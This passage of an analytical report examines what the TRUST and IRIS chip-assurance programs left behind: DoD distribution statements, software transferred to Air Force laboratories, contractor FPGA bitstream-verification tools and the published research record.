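Congress had adopted the new term by then, using it in the December 2024 law on the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC). Congress renumbered that law as 10 U.S.C. 4129 a year later. The law directs JFAC to validate evidence-based methods and to develop threat models for the whole supply chain, including design and packaging. It also calls for "adequate personnel" to standardize and automate data collection and analysis. That addresses the bottleneck RAMP found, but the law doesn't call for more people to prepare and image chips.

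The National Academies also recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon continue to develop quantifiable assurance. They warned that the Pentagon would have to accept and mitigate more risk than in the past to get commercial chips in time, and that it still lacked a comprehensive approach.

Putting the policy into practice has been slow. In March 2026, nine months after its release, organizers of a workshop listed in GOMACTech's *Technical Program* planned to explain it to the industry, collect feedback and work through example cases with participants. NSA's first guidance on custom chips followed that August, three years after the RAMP pilot. According to Rambus, the guidance covers threats from a chip's initial requirements through packaging, delivery and user documentation, and generally treats protecting secrets as separate from assurance. This breadth fits the panel's thinking, but the panel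 had counted protecting secrets as part of assurance.

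## What stayed in government and what became public

TRUST and IRIS left behind equipment, software, trained people and published papers. Government laboratories received some of the equipment and software, while contractors kept other software and the people who wrote it. Outsiders can see only part of this because the Defense Department controls who may read its technical documents.

### Who may read a document

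The department labels each technical document with a distribution statement, which determines who may receive it. This is separate from classification. An unclassified report may still be closed to the public, and a classified one carries both markings. The rules go back to at least 1984, when the department issued the directive that the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on Technical Documents* (1987) replaced. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), has six statements:

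| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | Federal agencies |
| C | Federal agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its contractors |
| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible office approves |

The Defense Department used to have a seventh distribution statement, X, for unclassified documents containing technical data. Government agencies and private individuals and companies eligible to receive export-controlled data could read them, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoD Distribution Statements Definitions for Disclosure Authorization Form*. The department dropped X in August 2012, according to DTIC's *Distribution Statements for Use on Technical Documents, Journals Articles and Conference Proceedings*. Such documents now carry statement C, with export control as the reason.

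The 2008 proceedings of GOMACTech, a conference on chips for government use, show how the system works in practice. Dean Collins presented TRUST there in March. On June 1 the conference chair, Gerry Borsuk, wrote to participants to clarify the markings. The CD-ROM of the proceedings as a whole fell under statement X, as did every paper without its own marking. Only papers marked as approved for public release were free of restrictions. DARPA's overview of TRUST, which takes up two of the volume's at least 226 pages, had that approval, so anyone can read its list of teams, goals and techniques.

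A document can be restricted without being sensitive. A collection takes the marking of its most restricted part, so one export-controlled paper can restrict a whole volume of harmless ones. The department's technical archive treats unmarked documents as statement E. Some reports may therefore be unavailable to the public only because nobody asked for their release.

Officials must also give a reason for most restrictions. Several of the permitted reasons apply to chip inspection, including export control, a company's proprietary information and, since 2012, information about vulnerabilities. Another covers evaluations of a contractor's performance, which could include the detection rates that TRUST's performers achieved, although DARPA hasn't explained why it didn't publish them.

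Other parts of the rules favor openness. Contracted fundamental research normally receives statement A. The department also can't use the rules to withhold unclassified information about a program's costs unless another exemption applies, which helps explain why outsiders can learn more about these programs' budgets than about their results. The rules don't cover cryptographic information or electronic intelligence, so they may not apply to some of NSA's work on chips.

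### Equipment and software in government laboratories

The best-documented piece of equipment is the optical microscope at Crane. DARPA's announcement is good evidence that the Navy received it, but doesn't show how engineers have used it since. In 2016 Brett Hamilton, from Crane, prepared a National Academies workshop talk about cloned and imitation chips that his laboratory had examined. He distinguished recycled or mislabeled genuine parts from completely different parts made in an unknown factory, some possibly with altered functions. Crane was therefore analyzing suspect parts from the supply chain as well as test articles. The published abstract doesn't identify the chips or the instruments.

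The software is documented in more detail. *Gate-Level Commercial Microelectronics Verification with Standard Cell Recognition* (Hsia, 2015), a master's thesis, reports that Raytheon transferred its TRUST tools in 2012 to the Mixed Signal Design Center, part of the Air Force Research Laboratory in Ohio. A member of the center's staff sponsored the thesis. Before the transfer, Raytheon had used the tools only on TRUST's test cases. Afterward, researchers combined them with commercial software from Cadence to see whether they worked on ordinary circuits.

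The trials were much narrower than TRUST itself. The researchers knew that all the circuits were clean, so they could measure false alarms but not detection. They also didn't make or delayer any chips. They generated one netlist from the original design and another from the layout, then checked whether the two matched. Hsia describes five circuits:

| Circuit | Result |
|---|---|
| One-bit adder built from transistors | Complete match, after manual corrections |
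| Clocked inverter | Complete match |
| Controller for a common link between chips | Complete match |
| One-bit adder built from gates | Complete match when both netlists listed gates, but no match when one listed transistors |
| AES encryption circuit | Not finished, because the software could not produce the first netlist |

The manual corrections to the first adder included reordering components and matching some points. Such corrections are manageable for a one-bit adder but not for a chip with millions of transistors. Hsia expected the matches for the inverter and the controller because closely related Cadence programs had produced both netlists.

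Only the encryption circuit was large. Tatum estimated that an AES circuit needs 283,359 cells. At about four transistors per cell, that is more than a million transistors, roughly the chip size that TRUST set for its second phase. The work stopped before any comparison, so it doesn't show whether the TRUST tools could have handled a circuit of that size. Hsia also describes every step using Cadence's programs, which makes it hard to tell what Raytheon's own software contributed.

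Hsia then worked on a problem inspectors face when the images of a chip yield a list of transistors but the reference design lists gates. Her software recognizes groups of transistors that form standard gates and replaces each group with the gate. It succeeded about 90 percent of the time on circuits of up to 650 transistors, compared with the 100,000 that TRUST's first phase had called for.

These documents are strong evidence that the software reached a government laboratory, but weak evidence of how well it worked there. *Complex VLSI Feature Comparison for Commercial Microelectronics Verification* (Seery, 2014), an earlier thesis from the same school, confirms that the center had the TRUST process but had not tried it on real circuits outside the program. Hsia and Tatum both drew on Seery's work, so the three theses aren't independent accounts. They also end in March 2015 and don't show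 whether the center kept using the tools.

The theses may not reflect the center's best work, because students writing for the public could test only open designs. According to Tatum, TRUST's libraries included circuit blocks owned by the Defense Department, some of them classified.

### What contractors kept

Luna, which worked on FPGAs for both TRUST and IRIS, is the clearest example of knowledge staying with a contractor. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* (Graf, Harper and Lerner, 2012) describes software at Luna that could check a bitstream without the vendor's tools. DARPA had not known how to do this four years earlier.

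The software, which Luna called the Change Detection Platform, first converted the bitstream into a netlist. It then tried to match points in the netlist to points in the designer's code, and used simulation and mathematical proof to test whether the two versions did the same thing. It reported any feature without a counterpart as a difference.

A second program, the Functional Derivation Platform, was still in development. Like IRIS, it was meant to help buyers who had only a data sheet. The program would divide the circuit into its main functions and work downward, while grouping individual gates and working upward, until the two descriptions met. It would then turn the data sheet into precise statements and test them against the circuit.

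Luna also said it could produce a readable netlist from encrypted circuit blocks that other firms sold. Another use was recovering a design from an old FPGA whose source code was lost, so that engineers could move the design to a newer chip.

TRUST and IRIS paid for part of this work. Graf and his colleagues gave no test results, error rates or FPGA models, so their paper shows what Luna said it could do but not how well the software worked.

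In March 2013 Luna sold the division responsible for the software to MacAulay-Brown, a national security contractor in Dayton, Ohio. The sale included the division's intellectual property and employees, according to MacAulay-Brown (2013). Luna said it wanted to concentrate on fiber optics and depend less on government spending (Luna Innovations, *Luna Sells Secure Computing and Communications Group*, 2013). MacAulay-Brown did not say in its announcement whether the government had its own copy of the software.

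Jonathan Graf, who had led research at Luna, became director of technology for the division under its new owner and later founded Graf Research. By 2025 he had changed his approach. In *Securing Custom Computing Devices*, Graf (2025) listed Luna's reverse engineering as the "previous" way to verify a bitstream and described a "hard lesson" from an aircraft project. His slide shows several layers of subcontractors, connected by intellectual property agreements. The lesson was apparently that a technically sound method is of little use if the owners of the circuit blocks won't let anyone reverse engineer them. The GPS program later had similar trouble with licenses.

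Graf's current product, PV-Bit, avoids this conflict. A commercial program first checks that the designer's code matches the final netlist, and PV-Bit then checks that the netlist matches the bitstream. The company says the product respects the rights of FPGA vendors and circuit block owners. But PV-Bit needs the netlist, so it can't replace the older software when someone has only a bitstream and a data sheet.

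The government continued to fund this line of work. The Air Force awarded Graf Research about $1.1 million for software that checks FPGAs, in a project that began in 2019, according to Inknowvation's *Bootstrap Verification of FPGA Device Trust and Integrity*. Graf Research (2024) announced a conference paper on automatically inserting Trojans into designs to build a set of test cases like those ISI had made for TRUST.

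ISI moved on to other government programs, including an IARPA project on protecting FPGAs from tampering and a DARPA project in which it tested other teams' methods of checking FPGA firmware, according to slides from the USC Information Sciences Institute (2015). A later project looked for undocumented FPGA features, which Collins had called "private" functions in 2008. According to the USC Information Sciences Institute's *BRACE* page, the imaging techniques from TRUST and IRIS don't capture the effects of a bitstream. ISI's software therefore keeps a list of undocumented settings for each FPGA, checks the bitstream for them before loading, and watches for them while the chip runs.

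Two other organizations did similar work near the Air Force laboratory, but nothing links them directly to TRUST or IRIS. In April 2024, the laboratory announced a $24.5 million contract with Battelle, a research institute in Columbus, Ohio (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Air Force taps Battelle for trusted computing solutions for COTS microelectronics*, 2024). The work includes non-destructive tests, faster analysis software, checks on bitstreams and purchased circuit blocks, packaging, and radiation resistance. MacAulay-Brown had received $3.2 million under the same program in 2019. Luna's former division may have been involved, but the article doesn't identify which part of MacAulay-Brown did the work.

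The other is Riverside Research, which has been equipping a laboratory in Beavercreek, Ohio. Its undated brochure, *Assurance Research for Embedded Systems (ARES) Lab*, describes work on side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from a chip by measuring signals such as its electromagnetic emissions. The company also plans to alter chips physically, but the equipment it lists is mostly for measuring them from outside. It promotes the laboratory mainly for being unclassified, and says that most government facilities need classified space even to repeat published attacks.

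### What researchers published

Published research is the easiest output to judge because readers can examine the methods. The Princeton software is the best example from IRIS. Hsia's thesis is unusually open for work on TRUST, since its appendices contain all her code and list the standard cells in five of the program's test articles. By contrast, few of the papers in the 2026 survey came with software or data.

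National laboratories have also published some methods. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, by Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia, deals with layouts reconstructed from microscope images. Commercial design software is built for layouts that contain transistors, but images of a chip's wiring may show only metal. The Sandia team extended the commercial tools to compare the connections in these metal-only layouts.

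University researchers have also worked on the same problem as Luna. *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2024) combines open-source design software, tools that convert bitstreams into netlists, and commercial equivalence checkers to confirm that a finished FPGA design matches its source.

The government publishes general guidance more readily than findings about particular chips. All four of JFAC's hardware laboratories contributed to the Level 1 guide for FPGAs, which NSA updated in May 2024. Program offices have to ask JFAC for findings on a particular FPGA family.

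### Two readings of the public record

The published work may greatly understate what the government can do. Agencies have good reasons to hide their best results, and the Defense Science Board had advised them to. Practical skills, such as how to prepare a difficult sample, may also never appear in a paper.

If this reading is right, people with access to restricted work would refer to findings they can't publish, and contractors would have some methods before they become common in open research. There is evidence for both. The 2023 review panel heard classified briefings, and JFAC keeps classified findings on FPGAs. Luna described its bitstream software as unique in 2012, and university researchers were using similar tools openly by 2024. This comparison is weak evidence at best, since Luna was describing its own product and open tools may have existed well before 2024. Riverside Research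 says that published attacks often concern unprotected chips and that researchers rarely discuss attacks on protected ones in public, but it has an interest in saying so because it is offering to do that work.

The other reading is that the restricted capability is limited too. If so, officials who can see the restricted work should still report gaps, and the government should keep paying for research on the same problems. Both have also happened. The Pentagon admitted gaps in its laboratories' abilities in 2017, and the 2023 panel, which included NSA's head of hardware reverse engineering, reported gaps for the most advanced chips. A thin public literature could not have misled these people. Battelle's 2024 contract covers several problems that DARPA had taken on in TRUST.

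The admissions are imperfect evidence. The 2017 admission came in a budget request, which gave officials a reason to emphasize what their laboratories lacked. It also concerned JFAC, and an intelligence agency could have better equipment that it doesn't share. But NSA belongs to JFAC, and NSA's own guide allows partial inspection of chips that a laboratory can't fully delayer. Even if NSA can fully inspect such chips, it evidently can't or won't do so routinely for weapons programs.

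At the 2016 National Academies workshop, Harriet Goldman of MITRE, a nonprofit that advises the government, suggested examining whether classification and rules on sharing were unduly holding back the development and use of new capabilities. She also said that security specialists were in short supply, especially in fields such as reverse engineering, and that hardware analysis was labor-intensive and expensive. Secrecy about a laboratory's methods makes it harder to train newcomers or learn from universities. Riverside Research lists training among the purposes of its unclassified laboratory.

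Both readings can be true if they apply to different kinds of work. A few specialists may be able to do things with a particular chip that no published paper describes, while the government still can't inspect large numbers of advanced chips quickly. The evidence for limited routine capacity is stronger because it comes from several official sources over several years, whereas the evidence for exceptional hidden abilities is mostly indirect.

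The scores from TRUST's tests would show how well the best-funded teams around 2010 could find changes to chips, and how far published research was behind them.
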